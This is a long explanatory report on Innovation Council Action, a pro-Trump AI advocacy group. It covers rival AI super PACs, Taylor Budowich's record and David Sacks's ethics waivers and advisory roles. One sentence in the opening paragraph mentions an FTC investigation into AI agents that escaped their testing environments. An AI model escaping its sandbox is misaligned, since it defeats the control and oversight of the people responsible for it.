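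Within days Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the new AI czar. The others were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had spoken at the group's event in August. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part. Stan noted that the task force had no budget or statutory authority, and that Ferguson was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments.

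*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described two camps that the task force would have to reconcile. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, including a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews new models. Sacks and Michael were wary of new regulation or a slowdown, which they thought could reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could have "unintended consequences", so the appointments did not put supporters of regulation in control.

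The accord acquired deadlines only after the election. In December the White House said that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (SpaceX appears on that list because it had bought xAI.)

### Whether "aligned with Trump" still meant the same thing

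The president's position on state AI laws mostly stayed the same between March and November. The accord left the March recommendations in place, and a lawmaker who wanted a single, light federal standard still agreed with him as much in November as in March.

Trump's position on the safety of advanced models had become less clear, since he had gone from "hoax" to outside audits within a month. Innovation Council Action could support both positions without contradicting itself, because a group can oppose new laws and still welcome voluntary promises. For example, Nvidia had signed the accord, and Hashim found that the group still regularly posted videos of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other skeptics of AI regulation.

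Judging lawmakers would have been the difficult part. A Republican who, like Obernolte, supported preemption but wanted Congress to make audits compulsory was asking in March for more than the White House had proposed. By election day the president had endorsed the audits, and the remaining disagreement was over whether to require them by law. Bessent and Wiles might have counted this lawmaker as an ally, while Sacks would probably have seen the lawmaker's position as another step toward regulatory capture.

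The group would have had to take a side in its scorecard, but no public version exists to show which. Its posts suggest it would have sided with Sacks. If so, "aligned with Trump's agenda" had come to mean agreeing with one camp of his advisers, at least on AI safety, and a candidate who quoted the president's own accord could have failed the group's test.

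## What insiders and investigators said about the group's origins and its leader

When Innovation Council Action launched, AI companies and their executives had already committed nearly $200 million to the 2026 elections, by Popular Information's count. Almost all of that came from Leading the Future and Meta, which, like Trump, wanted fewer state AI laws, so it isn't obvious why his allies needed another group. Reporters mostly explained it by noting that the existing groups helped both Democrats and Republicans.

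### The AI election groups that already existed

A month before the launch, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) described three networks. Each had separate committees for Republicans and Democrats.

| Network | Known donors | Money | Republican arm | Democratic arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman, investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, AI company Perplexity | $50.1 million reported for 2025; more than $125 million announced | American Mission PAC | Think Big PAC |
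| Meta's super PACs | Meta | About $65 million | Forge the Future | Making Our Tomorrow |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million); others undisclosed | Nearly $50 million | Defending Our Values PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC |

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Popular Information. Those gifts add up to almost exactly what the group reported raising in 2025, so other donors probably gave little that year.

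The $125 million the network announced was about two and a half times what the super PAC had reported to the FEC. Some of the difference may have been unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future set up to run issue ads, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. The nonprofit had about $50 million in cash by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Innovation Council Action was therefore not the only pro-industry group to announce a total that outsiders couldn't fully check.

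Meta gave $45 million to a super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to another that works only in California. Axios separately reported that Meta was putting $65 million into its Republican and Democratic committees. This is probably mostly the same money, because the first two sums also total $65 million and Popular Information expected the American Technology Excellence Project to fund the two party committees.

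Public First is on the other side of the regulation debate. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. The group wanted to raise $75 million. Anthropic allowed its gift to be used only for policy education, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Such a gift still helps a group campaign, because the group can then spend other donors' money on elections instead of education.

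No large AI network worked only for Republicans. Some groups agreed with Trump about state laws, but each was also willing to help elect candidates who would vote against him on nearly everything else.

### What the AI groups borrowed from the crypto industry

Leading the Future's support for both parties was part of a strategy that had recently worked for cryptocurrency companies. Their super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors, and Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also a Fairshake spokesman.

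The method starts with a few donors putting up more money than most candidates could hope to raise and making sure politicians know. The super PAC then supports friendly candidates in both parties, so that the industry has allies whoever wins, and spends heavily to defeat a few opponents. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Other politicians can then see what might happen to them if they oppose the industry, so the super PAC doesn't have to attack them too.

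CNBC linked Fairshake's spending to the passage of a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) and to progress on a broader crypto bill. Fairshake may well have helped, but it is hard to say how much difference the $200 million made. Trump also supported the industry and had put Sacks in charge of crypto policy, and Brown, who was running in a state that Trump won easily, might have lost anyway.

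Campaign Legal Center argued that the big AI donors were closely following this model. Innovation Council Action seems to have copied only part of it. Budowich announced a very large sum and threatened to hold policymakers accountable, but he promised to support one president instead of building ties with both parties. That makes the threat much weaker against Democrats, most of whom already expect Trump's allies to oppose them.

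### The White House's complaint about Leading the Future

In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy with AI industry donations to Leading the Future, a network that had launched two months earlier without consulting Trump's team. An unnamed White House official told NBC that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" (Chuck Schumer leads the Senate Democrats) would not have the president's blessing, and that its donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

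The complaint was partly about Vlasto, who had been Schumer's press secretary and later chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York. The White House was also worried that money for AI-friendly Democrats could help their party win a majority in Congress, according to AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'*, which relayed the story but credited it to MSNBC.

"Run by Schumer acolytes" was at best half true, because the official left out Leading the Future's other leader, Zac Moffatt. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* identified him as a co-founder of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. His Republican background may not have reassured Trump's team much, because Romney became one of Trump's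 best-known Republican critics.

There was more evidence for the worry about Congress. Leading the Future gave its Republican and Democratic committees $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026. It gave them another $10 million each in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Popular Information found that the Democrats it had supported by mid-March were running in Illinois districts that Republicans were unlikely to win. Helping one Democrat beat another there would not affect which party controls the House. Leading the Future had also spent $2.3 million attacking Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. Its early spending had therefore not yet done the damage that the White House feared, though it could still support Democrats in closer races later.

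The official's warning was awkward because Leading the Future's donors included some of Trump's most generous supporters. Andreessen and Horowitz had given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024. In September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, as much as their two gifts to Leading the Future combined.

Andreessen and Horowitz don't appear to have taken much notice of the warning. They and their firm gave Leading the Future another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. There is also little sign that the White House punished them. Trump appointed Andreessen to PCAST, the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs, the same month Innovation Council Action launched. If Bloomberg was right, Andreessen Horowitz also influenced the December order against state AI laws, only two months after the warning.

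The White House evidently objected to how these donors spent their money in elections, not to their AI policy goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Leading the Future's positions would mostly match those of Sacks, which is consistent with Trump's allies wanting a Republican version of the same campaign. But the account of White House displeasure relies on an unnamed official, who may have been speaking for the president or only for some of his staff.

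### Leading the Future's case for supporting both parties

Vlasto and Moffatt said they would judge candidates by "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Axios. In a statement to Fox News about a later round of Republican primaries, Moffatt described the candidates their group was backing in similar terms.

There is a good practical argument for this. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party had that many seats. Republicans had failed to pass preemption even with majorities in both chambers. A company that wants a federal law to last through several elections needs some Democrats to vote for it and to keep supporting it when they are in power. An industry that had helped only Republicans would have fewer lawmakers to turn to whenever Democrats controlled Congress.

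The White House had its own good reason to disagree. A Democrat who votes for one AI bill also helps decide who chairs committees, which investigations go ahead and what happens to the rest of the president's agenda. Andreessen Horowitz may consider AI law worth that trade-off, but Trump had much more at stake in control of Congress, and no AI bill was likely to make up for losing it.

### The $5 million pledge to Byron Donalds

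Leading the Future also promised $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican whom Trump had endorsed for governor of Florida. Popular Information wrote that this was reportedly meant to strengthen the network's relationship with the White House, but it did not name anyone who said so.

On 4 March 2026, about a month after NBC reported the commitment, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state political committee, according to Jax Today (2026). Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, chairs the committee, and its listed address is a Staples store in Tallahassee. WGCU (2026) reported that the $3 million was its only funding and that the committee had put $2 million toward ads for Donalds. Apart from this gift, the transfers Axios reported for the first half of 2026 were equal for the two parties.

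Donalds's views on AI make the repair explanation more believable. In June he suggested that he disagreed with Trump's position on AI policy and doubted that the Senate could pass anything good, according to a Politico report relayed by BizPac Review (2026). The following month Public First began supporting him too. Its ad praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington", and Stewart said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). If Leading the Future had chosen candidates only for their commitment to a national framework, Donalds would have been an odd choice for $5 million in support.

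Donalds made his remarks after the pledge, though, so Leading the Future may not have known how much he disagreed. Its most likely motive was to please Trump, but it could also have wanted a good relationship with the probable next governor of a large state, who would decide whether to sign AI bills. An Emerson College poll in April had Donalds at 46% in the Republican primary, well placed to win with or without AI money. His campaign disputed that outside support could sway him on AI regulation.

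News of Innovation Council Action broke 25 days after the $3 million payment to support Donalds, so if the donors hoped that payment would persuade Trump's allies not to start their own group, it didn't work.

### Competing explanations for the new group

Budowich told Macias on the record that Trump had built the framework for AI and that the group "exists to make sure he doesn't fight that battle alone". The founder of any pro-Trump group would say this, and it doesn't explain why Leading the Future's help was not enough.

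Two publications gave a partisan explanation for the group's origins. Transformer described it as a solution to the White House's displeasure with Leading the Future, and Popular Information wrote that the group and Budowich's role in it were "designed to placate" Trump's allies. Neither named anyone involved who confirmed this, but the timing supports them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Budowich left the White House in September. The NBC report and the registration of Innovation Council PAC both came in October.

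These two accounts differ on who was behind the group. Popular Information wrote that "the AI industry" had tapped Budowich, which would make the group a peace offering from companies and investors, like the Donalds pledge but far larger. Macias's headline described a group "backed by Trump allies", which suggests that the president's side started it. Both could be true, since several of the industry's biggest political donors are Trump allies. Popular Information had no information about the group's donors, so it was inferring that the industry was responsible.

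Some evidence suggests that Trump's circle wanted to control the money as well as help Republicans. It was unusually eager to raise money. The Brennan Center found that Joe Biden was the only other president since 2010 whose super PACs raised significant sums after his election. They raised $57 million, when everyone expected him to run again. Trump can't run again, yet MAGA Inc. kept raising money. His second inauguration also raised a record $245 million, and he has said private donors will pay for a $400 million White House ballroom.

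But that pattern doesn't explain why a new organization was needed. MAGA Inc. could already take money from AI investors and spend it on Republicans, and donors who wanted to stay anonymous could give to Securing American Greatness, the nonprofit associated with it. A separate group might have appealed to donors who wanted their gifts spent only on AI, or who did not want to fund a committee with Trump's slogan in its name. This explanation is also an inference, because no source in the coverage of the launch said that control of the money was the reason.

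There is better evidence that the group was meant to pressure Republicans who resist preemption. Budowich's threat to policymakers who don't stand with the president is on the record, and a scorecard of loyalty to Trump on AI would have been most useful for finding Republicans who had strayed. The White House was already applying this kind of pressure early in 2026, when it pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he stayed defiant and still won his race for the state Senate. A call from the White House is easy for a legislator to ignore if nobody can follow it up with money, and $100 million would have made such calls more frightening.

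Public First also thought Republicans were worth competing for. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Still, if Innovation Council Action's main purpose was to discipline Republicans, it should have been active in the spring primaries, and it wasn't. That may mean it had a different purpose, or only that it didn't have the money.

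The last and most speculative explanation is that the group was preparing for the 2028 presidential election. It depends on Hashim's report that one of the directors named in a later filing appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President Vance's relationships with donors. A nonprofit supported by wealthy AI investors would be useful to anyone seeking the Republican nomination. But political consultants have many clients, and the group did not mention 2028 at its launch.

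The partisan explanation is the most convincing because it fits both the timing and the one clear difference between the new group and Leading the Future. It is also compatible with a desire to put pressure on Republicans, since Trump's allies could have wanted AI money to help their party against Democrats in November and to keep its members in line on state laws before then.

### Budowich's career

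Budowich's experience suited a campaign built around loyalty to Trump. During the 2020 election he was a senior adviser to Trump's campaign and chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. He later founded Securing American Greatness and MAGA Inc., which became the main super PAC supporting Trump in 2024. Birnbaum reported that Budowich also worked on the 2024 campaign itself.

After Trump won, Budowich became a deputy chief of staff at the White House. Popular Information reported that he left in September 2025 and quoted Stephen Miller, another senior Trump adviser, calling him "one of the true MAGA faithful".

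Reporters expected Innovation Council Action to adopt the same structure as MAGA Inc. and Securing American Greatness, a super PAC paired with a nonprofit. Someone who has run both kinds of organization knows which donors care about publicity and what each kind can pay for. Charles Gantt, an officer of Innovation Council Action, is also MAGA Inc.'s treasurer, according to Transformer.

Macias, Birnbaum and Popular Information did not mention any earlier work by Budowich on AI policy. That may not have mattered much, because Sacks and the White House had already written the policy. The group needed its leader to raise money and make politicians take it seriously, and Budowich's years with MAGA Inc. were good preparation for both.

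### What the House January 6 committee found

Budowich had also helped arrange advertising for the rally Trump held near the White House on 6 January 2021, shortly before a crowd attacked the Capitol. The House committee that investigated the attack subpoenaed him on 22 November 2021 for documents and a deposition.

In the accompanying letter, the House January 6 Select Committee (2021) said it had "credible evidence" of his involvement in the events it was investigating. He had reportedly asked a 501(c)(4) organization to run radio and social media ads encouraging people to attend. The committee also had "reason to believe" that he had directed about $200,000 to the organization to pay for the ads, from a source the organization did not know. The committee cited press reports that Caroline Wren, a Trump fundraiser, may have helped transfer some or all of the money.

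A subpoena letter states what investigators suspect before they question the witness, so it is weaker evidence than a later finding. Later accounts support the main points. Popular Information reported that investigators traced the money to Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune, and put the amount Budowich directed at more than $200,000. Mother Jones quoted a message in which he wrote, "Have big money for the rally on the 6th." It described the messages as the start of a flow of millions of dollars from Fancelli to several groups and organizers.

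The committee's letter connected Budowich with about $200,000 for advertising, a small part of the millions Fancelli gave. Truthout, relying on research by OpenSecrets, listed her gifts as including at least $1 million to Turning Point, $300,000 to Women for America First and $200,000 to State Tea Party Express. The State Tea Party Express gift matches the amount in the letter, but a matching round number isn't enough to identify the organization that ran the ads.

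The committee also obtained his text messages with Wren. In one, Budowich suggested that Trump end his speech with something like "Now go march on the capital [sic]. march to save America", according to Popular Information. Investigators asked him about it in his deposition. The text shows that he wanted Trump to send the crowd to the Capitol, but not that he wanted anyone to break in. The idea of a march was public. The committee's letter quoted a website for the rally that told people they would march to the Capitol at one o'clock.

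Budowich sued the committee to keep it from using his bank records, and lost. Popular Information, which is very critical of him, said he wanted to protect the source of the money, but it did not include a response from him or describe his legal arguments. People sue over subpoenas for many reasons, including privacy and doubts about a committee's authority, so neither the lawsuit nor its failure shows that he did anything illegal. Paying to advertise a political rally is ordinarily lawful.

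House Republicans later attacked the whole investigation in a report on the House Judiciary Committee's website, accusing the January 6 committee of presenting "uncorroborated, cherry-picked evidence that fit its narrative". That is a fair warning about how the committee selected and presented its material, but it applies less to the evidence on Budowich, which is largely his own messages and records of payments. A fuller set of messages could still change how the quoted ones read.

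The way the money moved is the part of this history most relevant to Innovation Council Action. If the committee was right, Budowich arranged for a nonprofit to run political advertising without knowing who was paying for it. When ProPublica looked into Wren's claim to have raised $3 million for the rally, it could not confirm how much the groups had raised or spent, because they did not have to disclose it. Outsiders have the same problem with Budowich's new group. His history doesn't show whether the $100 million existed, but it suggests that he knew how to keep donors' names from the public and was comfortable doing so.

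### Who chose him

No one has said publicly who chose Budowich to lead the group. Macias called him its founder, so he may have appointed himself. Popular Information wrote that the AI industry tapped him, which implies that donors chose him, but it did not say which donors or how it knew.

Sacks welcomed the group in his statement at the launch but did not say that he had any part in choosing its leader. Transformer and Popular Information both presented the group as a response to White House complaints, which might suggest that someone there approved of Budowich. Approval would not be surprising, since he had worked there six months earlier, but it would not mean that the White House chose him.

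The filing that Hashim found lists three directors, two of them executives at Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Budowich is not among them. A nonprofit's directors can normally appoint and remove the people who run it, so he may answer to them. Craft Ventures said that it was neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

In March, however, Budowich himself told Birnbaum that he did not plan to reveal the contributors' names, which suggests he had real authority over the group. He could have founded it and later accepted a board that others wanted, or the people behind the board could have recruited him at the start.

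## What official records show about David Sacks's role

Reports of Innovation Council Action's launch described its most prominent supporter, David Sacks, as an adviser to the White House or to the president. But three days earlier, Sacks had said his job as the president's AI and crypto czar was over. His exact position affects whether the administration had endorsed the group and which ethics rules he had to follow.

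### From czar to council co-chair

Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that he had chosen Sacks, a partner at Craft Ventures, for the new post of White House AI and crypto czar, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). McKenzie (2024) reported that Trump also picked Sacks that week to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Sacks started work around 20 January 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary official expected to work no more than 130 days in any 12 months. He took no pay, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

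Sacks's PCAST role initially came with his job as czar. Trump's order creating the council, which the Federal Register (2025) published in January, gave a seat to the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto", Sacks's formal title. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that the czar would co-chair the council. Trump did not name the first 13 members until 25 March 2026. Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies.

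The next day, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters reporter Bose. An administration official confirmed to Mitchell that Sacks was no longer czar (*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). He remained co-chair of PCAST alongside Michael Kratsios.

Sacks's remaining position, on PCAST, is less powerful. Bose noted that PCAST can only make recommendations, whereas as czar Sacks presided over a loosening of restrictions on AI chip shipments to China. But Sacks said he could now advise on "an expanded range of technology topics", according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*.

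Some outlets reported that he was still czar. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, a senior adviser to the president said Sacks would continue in his AI role. On 28 March the Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported in a headline that he had kept the czar's job. Sacks's own account is more reliable, because he was speaking on the record about his own job and the 130-day limit explains why he had to leave. The adviser may have meant only that Sacks would keep advising Trump on AI.

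When the group launched a day later, Birnbaum called Sacks "an AI adviser to the president". That was accurate, since PCAST advises the president and Sacks had just promised to keep helping advance Trump's AI framework. Macias called him "White House AI advisor", which many readers would have taken to mean he was still on the White House staff. Popular Information wrote that he had recently stepped down as czar, but didn't mention that he still had an official advisory role.

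### Whether he kept to 130 days

In September 2025, eight members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. In the letter, which Senator Warren's office (2025) published, they calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They wrote on the administration's 167th business day, so Sacks was within the limit only if he had done no government work on at least 37 of those days.

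The lawmakers cited a San Francisco Standard article in which Craft Ventures said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

Before he started, Sacks wrote on X in December 2024 that he would spend half his time in each place, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Half of a five-day week is exactly 130 days a year, so the plan was workable but left no room for extra days. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) counts any day on which an unpaid official does more than trivial work. A morning of policy calls from California could have counted as a day, which is presumably why the lawmakers asked about meetings and emails outside Washington.

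The limit matters because special government employees have looser ethics rules than regular staff. Senator Warren's office pointed out that Sacks could do paid work for Craft Ventures only because he had this status. According to OGE guidance quoted by the lawmakers, the status depends on "days of expected service", so an honest estimate that turned out too low would be less serious than a plan to stay longer. The lawmakers suspected such a plan because a White House colleague had reportedly said that Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

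They also noted that his exact number of days was not public. The closest thing to a total is his statement six months later that he had "used up" his time. That is slightly odd, because the limit applies to any 365 days in a row, so someone who works half of every week never runs out. Each new day worked replaces an old one in the count. Sacks may have worked more than half-time in some months, or the White House may have counted differently, but neither would mean that he exceeded the limit.

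### What "we" meant in his endorsement

In his two-sentence endorsement, Sacks predicted that the group would play "a critical role" in advancing the agenda of Trump and "this administration". He added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture."

"We" most naturally refers to the administration, which Sacks had just mentioned and whose agenda the group was supporting. But he did not say he was speaking for the White House, and Macias, Birnbaum and Popular Information quoted no endorsement from it. He could have meant everyone who supports Trump's AI policy. He had been the czar until that week, so he may have been speaking out of habit, or someone may have drafted the statement before he left.

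If Sacks was speaking for the administration, he was doing official work three days after saying he had no days left. It is fairer to treat the statement as a personal endorsement from someone close to the president, worded so that readers could easily assume he spoke for the administration. That ambiguity helped the group, because a Republican who thought the White House had approved of Budowich's $100 million threat had more reason to take it seriously.

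### What the ethics rules allow

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) sets standards of conduct for the executive branch and interprets the conflict-of-interest laws. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, enforces the Hatch Act, a 1939 law that limits federal employees' political activity.

The Hatch Act limits federal employees' political activity, meaning efforts to help or defeat a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan group. Regular employees generally may not ask for political donations even when off duty, but special government employees have to follow the act only while on duty. For an unpaid official like Sacks, being on duty means representing the government in an official capacity.

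The main conflict-of-interest law, a criminal statute, bars officials from working on a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an organization they work for or help run. The government can waive the ban if the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the official's work.

Outside experts on federal advisory committees often serve as special government employees too. The reports of Sacks's move did not specify his status on PCAST. If he is a special government employee there, the same rules apply and his PCAST days count toward the same 130-day limit. Committee members can get waivers more easily, because the government only has to decide that its need for their advice outweighs the conflict of interest. These rules do not cover members who represent an industry or another interest.

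The table applies the rules to a special government employee who wants to help a group like Budowich's.

| Action | Generally allowed | Likely to break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the group | Speaking for himself in his own time | Using his government title, or supporting its election work while on duty |
| Raising money for it | Asking people whom his official work doesn't substantially affect | Personally asking people whom it does affect, or using his title |
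| Helping to run it | Serving as an officer or director in his own time | Doing official work that directly affects its finances, without a waiver |

#### Endorsing it

Office of Government Ethics standards bar officials from using their title or authority to endorse an enterprise. Reporters identified Sacks by a title, but none quoted him using one. He praised the group for advancing an agenda and did not mention a candidate, a party or the midterms. But the group reportedly planned to spend heavily on elections, which might make it a partisan group under the Hatch Act.

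Sacks's endorsement was almost certainly lawful if he made it as a personal statement. If he made it on behalf of the administration, it would raise a real question under the Office of Government Ethics's standards and possibly under the Hatch Act.

#### Raising money for it

While Sacks was czar, his work affected nearly every AI company and many AI investors. These companies and investors were also the group's most likely donors. OGE's standards would have barred him from personally asking them to donate, even on his own time.

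That rule doesn't cover fundraising for political organizations such as super PACs. The Hatch Act covers it instead, and applies to special government employees only while they are on duty. As czar, Sacks could therefore have asked an AI executive for a gift to a pro-Trump super PAC while off duty, as long as he didn't use his office to do so, but he could not have asked the same executive for a gift to Innovation Council Action.

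Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter on 5 May 2025 that David Sacks was due to co-host a dinner that night for the crypto industry, at $1.5 million a person, to raise money for a super PAC aligned with Trump. Her letter relied on an Axios article from four days earlier, so it is evidence of the plan but not of what happened at the dinner.

Innovation Council Action was raising money by late 2025, according to Macias, so its fundraising overlapped with Sacks's time as czar for about three months or more. There is no public evidence that Sacks donated to the group or asked anyone else to. But the group keeps its donors secret, so outsiders can't check whether companies affected by his work donated to it. Donors could also have given hoping to please him without hearing from him, and the fundraising rule would not apply to that.

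#### Helping to run it

If Sacks had been a director or officer of the group, the conflict-of-interest law would have treated its financial interests as his own. For example, he would have had to stay out of a government decision about its tax status. He could probably still have worked on AI policy, because a new AI law rarely directly affects the finances of an advocacy group.

Nobody has reported that Sacks held any position at Innovation Council Action. Hashim found two Craft Ventures executives among the directors listed in the group's filing, which connects the group to Sacks's firm but doesn't show that he told them what to do.

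### His asset sales and ethics waivers

Sacks did need waivers for his investments, because as czar he worked on policy for industries in which he had a stake. White House counsel David Warrington granted the one for crypto in a memo dated 5 March 2025. (Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, attributed the memo to OGE, but The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar* identified Warrington as its author.)

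By then Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had also held shares in Coinbase and Robinhood.

Sacks kept some stakes in private companies. Weiss reported that his stake in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, made up about 2.5% of his total assets, and his stake in Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin, about 1.1%. Warren, citing the same memo, put all his remaining stakes in such companies at under 3.8% of his investments. Warrington concluded that the stakes were "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect Sacks's service, which is the legal test for a waiver.

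Warrington waived Sacks's conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole industry. Sacks could therefore help write stablecoin policy, but on its face the waiver did not let him work on a government contract with BitGo. The Lever called it a "blanket" waiver, which is a little too strong.

The percentages are hard to interpret without a total. If Sacks had $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, a small share of his wealth but a lot of money for an official to have in an industry whose rules he is helping to write. Warren asked OGE for the total value and for his confidential financial disclosure form.

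The second waiver covered AI. The Times dates both waivers to March 2025, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the second to June. Warrington's office probably issued it in March and published it later, since Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted the memo online on 13 June. Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

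Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report that Michigan Public (2025) carried in December. This count is consistent with the White House's statement that he had sold or was selling most of his AI assets, because shares in Meta can be worth more than stakes in dozens of start-ups. "Ties to AI" is also a broad category that included a large part of the software industry by 2025. Without values for the remaining stakes, neither the count nor the White House's statement shows how much he stood to gain.

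### The critics' case and the replies

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, has harshly criticized the waivers. She told Loizos that the crypto waiver was "graft". In the NPR report, she called the waivers a "sham" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. In the broadcast version, on Alabama Public Radio (2025), she said they gave Sacks "carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that could greatly affect his own finances.

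Her criticism is mainly about how the White House reached its decision. Warrington works for the president, who wanted Sacks in the job, and he wrote that the decision was ultimately up to the White House, although it had consulted OGE. Warren could not tell whether OGE had supported the waiver. But the law leaves the decision to the part of government that appoints the official, so even a poorly reasoned waiver can allow the official to do the work.

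The Times reported that Sacks's public filings omit the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, which makes it hard to tell whether he has profited from his government service. The Times made a stronger claim in its headline, that he is benefiting himself. The dates matter because someone who sells after announcing a favorable policy may get a higher price than one who sells before.

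*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, makes a broader charge, that Sacks steered Trump's AI policy "to the benefit of industry". Sacks did argue for lighter rules on AI, and his firm's investments could gain from them. But Trump had openly promised such policies, and many people without AI investments support them. To show corruption, critics would need evidence that what Sacks owned changed his advice.

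In March 2025, after Trump said that a national crypto reserve would include Solana, critics accused Sacks of boosting his own portfolio. His main reply was that he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began. This is a good answer to the charge about Solana, but it doesn't cover company shares and funds. Warren noted that on 5 March he was still selling three holdings in the industry.

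Some of Sacks's defenders made broader claims than he did. Cameron Winklevoss, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Gemini, wrote that Sacks would not share in "any of the economic upside", but Sacks could have shared in some of it through his stakes in BitGo and Lightning Labs.

Loizos reported that Craft Ventures was also clearing its AI and crypto deals with White House ethics staff. If it did this consistently, Sacks was less likely to acquire new conflicts of interest while in office, although the White House that reviewed the deals had also granted the waivers.

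Official documents and letters show that Sacks sold substantial investments, kept others, and had written permission to work on policy that could affect those he kept. Claims that he profited from his post, stayed past his time limit, or shaped policy to suit his portfolio are still allegations.

### Whether any authority has found a violation

No court, prosecutor or ethics agency is publicly known to have found that Sacks broke any of these rules. The eight members of Congress asked whether he "may have exceeded" the time limit but had not concluded that he did.

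This would be stronger evidence in his favor if the agencies had been more independent of the president. Trump fired the Senate-confirmed director of the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (OGE) about a month before Warrington signed the crypto waiver. Warren addressed her questions to the acting director, Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. Trump announced a nominee for the permanent post on 23 June 2026, according to OGE.

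The Hatch Act is also hard to enforce against White House staff. For years the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) reported their violations to the president, who decided whether to discipline them. The watchdog group CREW wrote in *White House staff will now face real consequences* that more than 100 complaints against senior officials in Trump's first term led to no discipline. In May 2024 the office said it would start taking such cases to an independent board. The office withdrew that policy on 25 April 2025, three months after Sacks started work, in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025). CREW criticized the change in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act*.

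Congress may be able to learn more. The eight lawmakers could not force Sacks to answer in 2025 because they were in the minority. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as Miller reported, so from early 2027 the committees they control will be able to subpoena the dates he sold his investments and the White House's count of the days he worked.

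## What election and company filings show about the $100 million

The filings begin in October 2025, when a super PAC called Innovation Council PAC registered with the FEC. Innovation Council Action announced its plans five months later. Transformer found that the PAC had listed Charles Gantt as its treasurer and, in early filings, InnovationCouncil.com as its website. The nonprofit uses the same site.

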